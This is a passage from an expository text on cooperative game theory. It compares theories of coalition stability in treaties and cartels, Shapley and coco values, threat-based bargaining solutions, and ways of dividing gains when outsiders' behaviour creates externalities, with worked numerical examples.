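Once country 3 has left, countries 1 and 2 earn 1/8 each as a pair and nothing if they separate, so under Ray and Vohra's theory of binding agreements they stay together. Country 3 foresees this and leaves. The theory therefore predicts a pair and a free rider, with a total payoff of 5/8 instead of 1.

In the three-firm market, the same theory predicts that if one firm leaves, the remaining pair breaks up, so the cartel of all three is stable. The result differs from the one for three countries because a firm expands when the other two cut their output, while a country has no reason to emit more when the other two emit less.

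Ray and Vohra's prediction depends on their assumption that coalitions can only break into smaller ones. In their illustration, all the players start negotiating in one room, and some may leave for a room of their own, but a group that has left cannot sign an agreement with anyone outside it. Separating would therefore be final for countries 1 and 2, and they would get nothing. Ray and Vohra present this assumption as a limitation and say that allowing any coalition to form is "far from trivial".

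Chander assumes instead that coalitions can merge again, as in the earlier discussion of Maskin's example. Suppose that it takes one period to restore the full agreement after countries 1 and 2 separate, and that a payoff in the next period is worth β times the same payoff now. Countries 1 and 2 then prefer separating to staying together if β/3 is more than 1/8, that is, if β exceeds 3/8. Country 3 gains nothing by leaving, since it gets the same 1/3 one period later. In this account, separating is the pair's own best choice, so it need not be a threat against country 3.

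The weak point is the expectation that country 3 will come back. Suppose countries 1 and 2 expect it to refuse every time. Separating would then only postpone their 1/8, so they form a pair at once. Country 3 anticipates this and refuses, because 3/8 is more than 1/3. These expectations also support an equilibrium in Chander's repeated game. Chander links such outcomes to impatience and says they occur when β is below 3/8, but this equilibrium exists however patient the countries are.

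Chander has two other reasons for setting these outcomes aside. Identical countries that choose independently have no way to decide which of them should free ride. And if each were equally likely to do so, they would average 5/24, so all of them should recognise the full agreement as the better solution and expect the others to do the same. This argument uses Schelling's idea of a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because it stands out. It is plausible when the countries are alike and start at the same time, but less so once country 3 has publicly walked out, because the others then know which country intends to free ride.

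Chander extends the argument to any number of identical countries. Whenever they are divided into several coalitions, the members of the largest one earn less than they would in the grand coalition, so they gain by dissolving their coalition if this eventually leads back to the grand coalition. Their separation raises total emissions and harms the remaining coalitions, which makes leaving the grand coalition less attractive for those coalitions too. The largest remaining coalition then dissolves, and so on until every country is alone and all have a reason to reunite.

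Chander says that the same analysis applies to a market of identical firms. With five firms instead of three in the running example, the two theories give opposite answers there as well. An equal split of the cartel's 36 gives each firm 7.2. If one firm leaves and the others stay together, the four earn 16, or 4 each. Ray and Vohra's method then gives the following sequence:

1. If all five firms are alone, each earns 4.
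2. With two pairs and a single firm, the market has three sellers that earn 9 each, or 4.5 for each firm in a pair. If one pair separated, the other would also do better apart, and everyone would end up with 4. The pairs therefore stay together.
3. The group of four is not stable, because two of its members can leave as a pair and raise their earnings from 4 to 4.5 each. The other two are then a pair as well.
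4. The firm that left first ends up with 9. This is more than 7.2, so it has a reason to leave the cartel. An unequal split cannot prevent this, because some firm always receives 7.2 or less.

The market therefore settles at a total profit of 27 instead of 36. Ray and Vohra report that the outcome is inefficient with five, six, seven or eight firms, while an efficient agreement exists for all other numbers up to nine. They attribute this pattern to whether any grouping between full cooperation and none is stable. If one is, a firm can profit by leaving the cartel. Otherwise, a firm that leaves can expect only the ordinary equilibrium, so the cartel holds.

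When outsiders act separately, an equal split of 7.2 per firm is in the core of the five-firm market. The gamma values are 4 for one firm, 5.76 for two, 9 for three and 16 for four, all far below what the equal split gives them. On Chander's reasoning, if one firm left, the other four would all separate because they expect to return to 7.2 each, and the firm that left would gain nothing.

Ray and Vohra find inefficient outcomes in a wide range of games with at least three players. They see this as a challenge to a common belief among economists, often traced to Ronald Coase, that people who have full information and can sign binding agreements will exploit every possible gain. In the public goods economy they also study, the grand coalition often splits into one group that pays for the good and some free riders. In *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (2001), they return to this problem with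 a model in which each coalition rationally predicts how the whole society will be grouped when it forms. Chander replies that stable but inefficient groupings appear only if one restricts how coalitions can form, or if players are short-sighted or very impatient.

Neither assumption about merging suits every case. A firm that has sold its plant to a rival, or signed a long exclusive contract, cannot easily rejoin its former partners, so Ray and Vohra's one-way process describes its situation well. A country that has left a climate treaty can usually apply to rejoin. But the remaining members would have to give up their own cuts in the meantime, and be confident that doing so would bring the country back.

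## How the gains are divided under each definition

A stable agreement can leave a lot to bargain over. If outsiders act separately in the three-firm market, each firm must get at least 9 of the 36, and the core does not determine who gets the other 9. The Shapley value does. Rearranging its formula shows how the shares depend on outsiders:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(N∖S)],

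where the sum again runs over all coalitions S that contain i. Player i's share rises with the value of every coalition that includes i, and falls with the value of the outsiders whom that coalition would face. With two players, player 1 gets ½[v(N) + v({1}) − v({2})].

Because the three firms are identical, each gets 12 under every definition. The shares differ between definitions when some players can do more harm than others, or lose less by doing it.

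### A threat that costs more than it takes away

In 1952 J. C. C. McKinsey published a two-player game that exposes a weakness of the worst-case value. Luce and Raiffa discuss it in *A Survey of the Theory of Games* (1954). Only player 2 has a choice, between an outcome where player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 0, and one where player 1 gets 0 and player 2 loses 1,000.

Player 1 cannot rule out the second outcome, so v({1}) = 0. Player 2 can guarantee 0 by choosing the first outcome, so v({2}) = 0. Together they can get 10. The Shapley value therefore gives each player 5, as if player 2 could deprive player 1 of the 10 without losing anything. Luce and Raiffa remark that the characteristic function is perfectly symmetrical although the game is not.

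The two zeros come from different choices by player 2. Player 1 gets zero when player 2 pays the 1,000, and player 2 gets zero when it does not pay. Each zero is correct as a guarantee, but the players could not both get zero if negotiations broke down.

This differs from the earlier objection that outsiders would not carry out a costly threat. Even if player 2 could bind itself to lose 1,000, it would be very badly off if the talks failed, and that should weaken its claim to half of the 10. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) quotes a passage in which Shapley reports the criticism that the characteristic function gives a threat that hurts both sides as much weight as one that hurts only its target. Shapley adds that this criticism has little force in constant-sum games.

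### Counting the cost

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory of bargaining to situations with threats. With side payments, his solution works as follows:

1. Each player announces a threat and must carry it out if the negotiations fail. The two threats together would give the players t₁ and t₂.
2. The players then agree on the outcome with the largest total, s, and share the gain over t₁ + t₂ equally. Player 1 gets t₁ + ½(s − t₁ − t₂), which equals ½(s + t₁ − t₂).
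3. Since s is fixed, player 1 wants a threat that makes t₁ − t₂ as large as possible, and player 2 wants one that makes it as small as possible. They are playing a zero-sum game over the difference between their payoffs.

Let d be the value of that zero-sum game. The players then receive

x₁ = ½(s + d) and x₂ = ½(s − d).

In McKinsey's game, player 1's payoff minus player 2's is 10 if player 2 does no harm and 1,000 if player 2 carries out the threat. Player 2 prefers the smaller difference, so d = 10. The total to be divided, s, is also 10, so player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets 0. The threat gains player 2 nothing because carrying it out would hurt player 2 more than player 1.

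Looking at differences can also reveal an advantage that the guarantees miss. Kohlberg and Neyman give this example:

| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 chooses Left | Player 2 chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Each player can guarantee an average of at most 0, so the worst-case values split the maximum total of 3 equally. But by playing Top, player 1 gets 1 more than player 2 whatever player 2 does. This makes d = 1, which gives 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2.

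For two players with side payments, the main theories of bargaining and arbitration with threats all give this answer, as Kalai and Kalai found in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013). They call it the coco value, short for "cooperative–competitive". The name comes from a way of splitting any two-player game into two parts. If an outcome pays the players a and b, then

(a, b) = (½(a − b), ½(b − a)) + (½(a + b), ½(a + b)).

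The coco value splits a two-player game into a zero-sum game and a team game in which both players always receive the same payoff. It then adds the minimax value of the zero-sum game to the best outcome of the team game.

In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) apply this to two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. The best joint plan sends vendor 1 to the beach and vendor 2 to the airport, for a total of $680. Half of that is $340. Vendor 1's advantage in the zero-sum part is $100, which is added to vendor 1's half and subtracted from vendor 2's, so they get $440 and $240. Vendor 1 earns $600 at the beach and pays vendor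 2 $160 to stay away.

The worst-case values give the same split here, because each vendor's most profitable choice also hurts the other most. The vendors can guarantee themselves the $300 and $100 they would earn without an agreement. The methods give different splits only when one side would have to reduce its own earnings to harm the other.

Kalai and Kalai show that the coco value is the only value that satisfies five axioms. The players must receive the largest possible total. A player who earns more than the other in every outcome must receive more. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs must add the same constant to that player's share. Adding a strategy that only mixes existing ones must leave the shares unchanged. Finally, a player must never lose by gaining a strategy. This last axiom fails for Nash equilibrium, as the earlier example of a harmful subsidy suggests. An arbitrator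 still has good reason to adopt it, because players might otherwise hide some of their options.

### The factory and the fishery

Suppose a fishery earns 12, and a factory upstream could destroy that income by spending 1 but would gain nothing from doing so. The factory's share of the 12 is different under each of three definitions of a coalition's value.

| Definition | Factory alone | Fishery alone | Both | Factory's share | Fishery's share |
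|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Nash value | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Threat difference | −1 | 0 | 12 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

In the last row, the factory can leave the fishery alone and end up 12 behind it, or spend 1 and end up only 1 behind. It threatens to spend the 1, so d = −1 and it gets ½(12 − 1) = 5.5.

Which answer is right depends on what the factory can commit to. The Nash value of 0 applies if it cannot commit at all. Once the talks had failed, it would have no reason to spend 1, and the fishery, knowing this, would pay nothing. The threat-difference value applies if the factory can bind itself to destroy the income if there is no agreement, for instance by signing a contract with a demolition firm. The factory would then lose 1 if the talks failed, and the fishery can use this in the bargaining. The worst-case value of 6 also includes the benefit of such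 a commitment to the factory, but leaves out its cost.

The cost of carrying out the threat therefore affects the factory's share only in the last row. At a cost of 10 that share falls to 1, and at 12 or more it is 0, while the worst-case value still gives the factory 6. Kohlberg and Neyman include expected fines and prison terms among such costs. By their method, a law that fined the factory 11 for the destruction would end the extortion, but by the worst-case method it would leave the factory's share at 6.

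Even under the threat-difference value, the factory can commit to a threat but not to a demand. If it could also commit to refusing anything less than 11, the fishery would do better to pay 11 and keep 1.

Xiang, Luo and Yang (2025), in *The Allocation of Interests and The Maximization of Each Player's Benenfits*, compare the same three approaches for coalitions of any size. They attribute the "rational threat" function to John Harsanyi and the "defensive equilibrium" function to Roger Myerson. Under rational threats, a coalition and its outsiders each try to maximise their own total minus the other side's, and each side's value is what it would earn if both carried out their threats. In a defensive equilibrium, each side maximises its own total, so this function is the same as the Nash value with united outsiders.

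Xiang and colleagues criticize all three functions. They argue that the minimax function exaggerates the hostility of outsiders, since a player's guarantee lies below its Nash payoff whenever the game is not zero-sum. The guarantee is often much lower, but not always. In Nash's two-player example, each player both guarantees and earns −1. Xiang and colleagues object to the other two functions because several pairs of strategies may satisfy the definition and give different values.

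Having more than one equilibrium is a problem for Myerson's function, because different equilibria can produce different shares. It matters less for Harsanyi's, because all optimal threats in a zero-sum game lead to the same difference v(S) − v(N∖S), and the rearranged Shapley formula uses only that difference. The choice among optimal threats can therefore change a coalition's value without changing anyone's share.

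### Threats among many players

An earlier draft by Kalai and Kalai, *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010), explains why the coco value is harder to define for larger groups: a zero-sum game with more than two players has no simple minimax value. Harsanyi's way round this was von Neumann and Morgenstern's own step of setting a coalition against everyone else. Let U(p, r) be the total payoff of S and W(p, r) that of the outsiders, as before. With joint randomising allowed, define

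δ(S) = maxₚ minᵣ [U(p, r) − W(p, r)].

δ(S) is the largest amount by which S can guarantee that its total payoff exceeds the outsiders' total. By the minimax theorem, δ(N∖S) = −δ(S), so a single zero-sum game determines the value for both sides. The worst-case value uses two separate games, one over S's payoff and one over the outsiders' payoff.

Kohlberg and Neyman give player i the amount

γᵢ = (1/n) × (δᵢ,₁ + δᵢ,₂ + … + δᵢ,ₙ),

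where δᵢ,ₖ is the average of δ(S) over all coalitions of k players that include i. One gets the same result by putting δ(S) in place of v(S) − v(N∖S) in the Shapley formula. The last term, δᵢ,ₙ, is the total available, so everyone starts from an equal share and gains or loses according to the threats they can take part in.

Their main theorem is that this is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

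- Efficiency: the players receive the largest total they can achieve.
- Balanced threats: if no coalition smaller than the grand coalition can push its total above that of its outsiders, everyone receives the same.
- Symmetry: players with identical payoffs and interchangeable strategies receive the same.
- Null player: a player who always earns 0 and cannot affect anyone's payoff receives 0.
- Additivity: if the players are involved in two unrelated games, each receives the sum of what the two games would give separately.

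The distinctive condition, balanced threats, rules out the worst-case method, which can give players unequal shares even when nobody has a threat worth making. Suppose player 1 can choose between an outcome that gives 3 to each player and one that gives 0 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. If player 1 threatened to choose the second outcome and did so, player 1 would lose 3 and player 2 would lose 2. The worst-case values are 3 for player 1, 1 for player 2 and 6 for both together, which lead to shares of 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. Under balanced threats, each player gets 3.

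In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, one of n people is a regulator. If the regulator approves a project, all n people earn 1 each; otherwise they earn nothing. With one other person, the regulator has no advantage, since refusing hurts both equally, and each gets 1. With three others, the regulator gets 1.5 and the others get 5/6 each, because the regulator and two allies can approve the project and together earn 2 more than the one outsider. As the group grows, the regulator's share approaches a quarter of the total. Under the worst-case value, the regulator gets 2.5 out of 4 with three others, and its share approaches half as the group grows.

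If the regulator loses an amount c by refusing, its share among four people is 1.5 − c/4, which falls to an equal share of 1 at c = 2. The worst-case value stays at 2.5 for any c. In a large group that needs approval from two regulators, the two together get about 42 per cent of the total. They get a twelfth if approval from either is enough. Requiring a second approval therefore makes corruption more tempting, and letting people apply to either of two regulators makes it less tempting.

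In the version of the paper published in 2021, Kohlberg and Neyman extend the value to players with private information and account for a player's ability to share information selectively.

### A market with one expensive producer

In the three-firm market, the definitions can divide the gains very differently when the firms' costs differ. Suppose again that C pays 3 to make each unit, while A and B have no costs. Without an agreement, A and B each make 3.75 units and earn about 14.06, and C makes 0.75 and earns about 0.56. Together, the three can still earn 36 by leaving production to A and B. The table gives the Shapley value for each way of valuing coalitions.

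| Assumption about outsiders | A and B each | C |
|---|---|---|
| They do their worst | 12 | 12 |
| They make their threats at cost | 14.63 | 6.75 |
| They unite and pursue their joint interest | 15.5 | 5 |
| Each pursues its own interest separately | 15.75 | 4.5 |
| They keep to their equilibrium output | 16.69 | 2.63 |

In the first row, C does as well as its rivals because it can also flood the market. Making 12 units would cost C 36 and the others nothing, but this doesn't affect the worst-case values, which are zero for every firm alone and every pair.

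The threat-difference value takes this cost into account. If A and B oppose C, the pair's best threat is to make 6 units and C's is to make 4.5. The price would be 1.5, so the pair would earn 9 and C would lose 6.75, which puts C 15.75 behind. If A opposes B and C, each side makes 6 units at no cost, the price is zero and neither side is ahead. C's share is therefore (−15.75 + 0 + 36)/3 = 6.75.

C gets the least under the definition in which outsiders keep to their equilibrium output. A and B could then earn about 31.6 without C, because under this definition C would keep making only 0.75 units even after they cut back and raised the price. Under the Nash values, C would expand to 2 units and A and B would earn only 25 without it, so C's agreement is worth more to them.

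### Shares when the outsiders' grouping matters

The rows for united and separate outsiders in the last table use different entries of the same partition function, but the Shapley formula takes only one value per coalition. *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities* (Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 2017) surveys the many proposals for choosing that value. Shapley's axioms lead to a single division of the gains when there are no externalities, but their natural extensions to games with externalities do not.

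The paper's own method is to take a weighted average of a coalition's values over all groupings of the outsiders, then apply the Shapley formula. Each grouping's weight is its probability of forming if the outsiders arrive one by one. The k-th to arrive stays alone with probability 1/k and otherwise joins an existing group, chosen with probability proportional to its size. Three outsiders all remain separate with probability 1/6, form a pair and a single with probability 1/2, and unite with probability 1/3. With two outsiders the weights are equal, so C gets 4.75 in the market above.

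Two small games show how much the proposals can differ. In both, three players can earn 1 together. Player 1 can also earn 1 alone, but only if players 2 and 3 form a coalition in the first game, and only if they stay separate in the second. No other coalition earns anything.

| Rule | Player 1 needs the others together | Player 1 needs the others apart |
|---|---|---|
| Myerson's extension of 1977 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ |
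| Value with outsiders separate | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ |
| Value with outsiders united | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Average over groupings | ½, ¼, ¼ | ½, ¼, ¼ |

Macho-Stadler and colleagues think such similar games should give players 2 and 3 the same payoffs, an axiom they call "similar influence". They also criticise Myerson's rule for giving players 2 and 3 nothing in the first game, even though player 1's income depends on what they do. Averaging is appealing if nobody can tell how the outsiders will organise themselves. But it is hard to justify giving weight to groupings that would not last if the outsiders' choice is predictable, as in the market where the two remaining firms would earn more apart.

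de Clippel and Serrano (2007), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, separate what a player adds to a coalition from the effect of what the player does next. Take the original market with three identical firms, and suppose that A leaves its pair with B. The pair earned 16, and B earns 9 if A stays alone. The loss of 7 is A's "intrinsic" contribution. If A then joins C, B's profit rises to 16, an externality of 7 in B's favour that cancels the loss.

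If a player's share may depend only on intrinsic contributions, efficiency and equal treatment lead to the Shapley value computed with each outsider acting alone. de Clippel and Serrano call this the "externality-free" value and use it as a reference point, but do not recommend it as the final division. They derive upper and lower limits around it from the weaker requirement that a player's share should not fall when its total effects on coalitions rise. The difference between a player's share and this reference point then serves as a tax or subsidy for the externality.

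The Shapley value sometimes gives the same shares however outsiders group themselves. In Maskin's example, a player earns 9 if the other two form a pair and nothing if all three stay alone, and the shares are 7.5, 8 and 8.5 whether outsiders unite or separate. De Clippel and Serrano prove that, under mild axioms, the grouping doesn't change the shares whenever the externalities affect all players symmetrically. But the core of the same game is empty if outsiders unite and nonempty if they separate, so the assumption about outsiders can still decide whether an agreement is stable.

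If the partition function comes from Nash equilibrium play, none of these extensions brings back threats that would hurt whoever carried them out. The fishery faces only one outsider, so averaging over groupings changes nothing, and the factory still gets 0.

### Maschler's measure of power

In *The Power of a Coalition* (1963), Michael Maschler proposed a more radical change, replacing the characteristic function with a measure of each coalition's power that depends on the players' "psychology" as well as the rules of the game. That psychology includes their bargaining abilities, moral codes, roles in the various coalitions and prior expectations. Maschler called the information this measure requires the players' "standard of fairness", represented it by a partition function, and discussed how to determine it from experiments and from theory.

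Every game becomes constant-sum when coalitions are measured by power. In the three-firm market, for example, suppose the worst-case values apply, so that a pair and a single firm facing each other have nothing without an agreement and 36 between them with one. If the firms think it fair for the two blocs to split the gain equally, each bloc has a power of 18. If they think it fair to split it per head, the pair has 24 and the single firm 12. The two powers add up to 36 either way.

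With equal splits between blocs, no division satisfies everyone, because each firm could claim 18. With splits per head, only 12 each satisfies everyone. Under the worst-case values alone, any division without a negative share satisfies everyone, so most of the narrowing comes from the standard of fairness. The Shapley value is 12 each under both standards. An equal split between blocs does not change the Shapley value in any game, because it leaves the difference v(S) − v(N∖S) unchanged.

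Maschler's approach has the advantage that experiments can inform it, but one can no longer compute a coalition's power from strategies and payoffs alone. Two groups of people with different moral codes could play the same game and have different powers.

### Threats as limits on the division

All the rules so far let a coalition's value affect the shares even if the coalition would have no reason to leave. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, argue for treating coalitional threats as limits instead. Their solution, in its symmetric form, maximises the product

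(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

over the divisions that no coalition can block, where dᵢ is what player i gets from doing nothing. They derive it from versions of Nash's bargaining axioms and one new axiom about scaling up payoffs. When d is zero and side payments are possible, the solution comes as close to equality as the threats allow.

Suppose two people can share 100 and would get nothing if they failed to agree. If one of them could instead take a job that pays 30, that person should still get 50, because an equal split already pays more than the job and leaving is therefore no threat. Subtracting the outside option first and splitting the remaining 70 equally would give that person 30 + 35 = 65. The job would matter only if it paid more than 50. Vohra and Ray credit this argument to a 1989 experimental study of bargaining by Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton.

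Suppose three players share 100, and players 1 and 2 could earn 80 as a pair, while any other pair or single player would earn nothing. The Shapley value gives players 1 and 2 about 46.7 each and player 3 about 6.7. In Vohra and Ray's solution, a breakaway pair would follow the same rule and split its 80 equally. An equal division of the 100 is then unstable, because players 1 and 2 could each get 40 instead of 33.3 by leaving. Giving one of them 40 is enough to prevent this, so either player 1 or player 2 gets 40 and the other two players get 30 each. If the pair could earn only 60, its members would get no more than 30 each by leaving, so all three players would get 33.3.

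The weak point is the assumption that a breakaway group must share by the same norm. If the players receive 40, 30 and 30, player 2 could offer to form a pair in which player 1 gets 45 and player 2 gets 35, and both would gain. The core allows such offers, so it excludes this division. Vohra and Ray rule them out because player 1 would expect the pair to divide its earnings equally. That expectation seems reasonable where the norm is strong, but less so between two firms that can sign a contract with unequal shares before they leave.

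Their restriction also produces an agreement in some games with an empty core. If any two of the three players could earn 80, the solution is 40, 40 and 20 in some order, although the players are identical. The Shapley value gives each player 33.3, but any two could then leave and get 40 each.

For games with externalities, Vohra and Ray work out the threats by backward reasoning, as in their theory of binding agreements. With identical firms the result is the same as there: a firm that leaves can expect only 9, so an equal split of 12 each is safe. With C's cost at 3, the steps are as follows:

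1. If A leaves, B and C earn 16 as a pair and about 14.6 apart, so they stay together and A earns 16. The same is true for B.
2. If C leaves, A and B earn 25 as a pair and about 28.1 apart. They separate, and C earns only 0.56.
3. A and B must therefore receive at least 16 each. The most equal division that satisfies them is 16, 16 and 4, and no pair can improve on it for both its members.

C's share of 4 is close to the 4.5 and 5 it gets under the Nash-based Shapley values, but for a different reason. C gets whatever A and B cannot credibly demand, and its power to flood the market does not affect its share.

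With larger cost differences, there may be no division that satisfies every firm. In one of Vohra and Ray's examples, the price is 23 minus total output and the three firms have unit costs of 1, 3 and 5. A cartel would earn 121. By leaving alone, the firms could earn 64, 36 and about 21.8 respectively, because the other two would stay together. These amounts add up to slightly more than 121, so the cartel cannot form.
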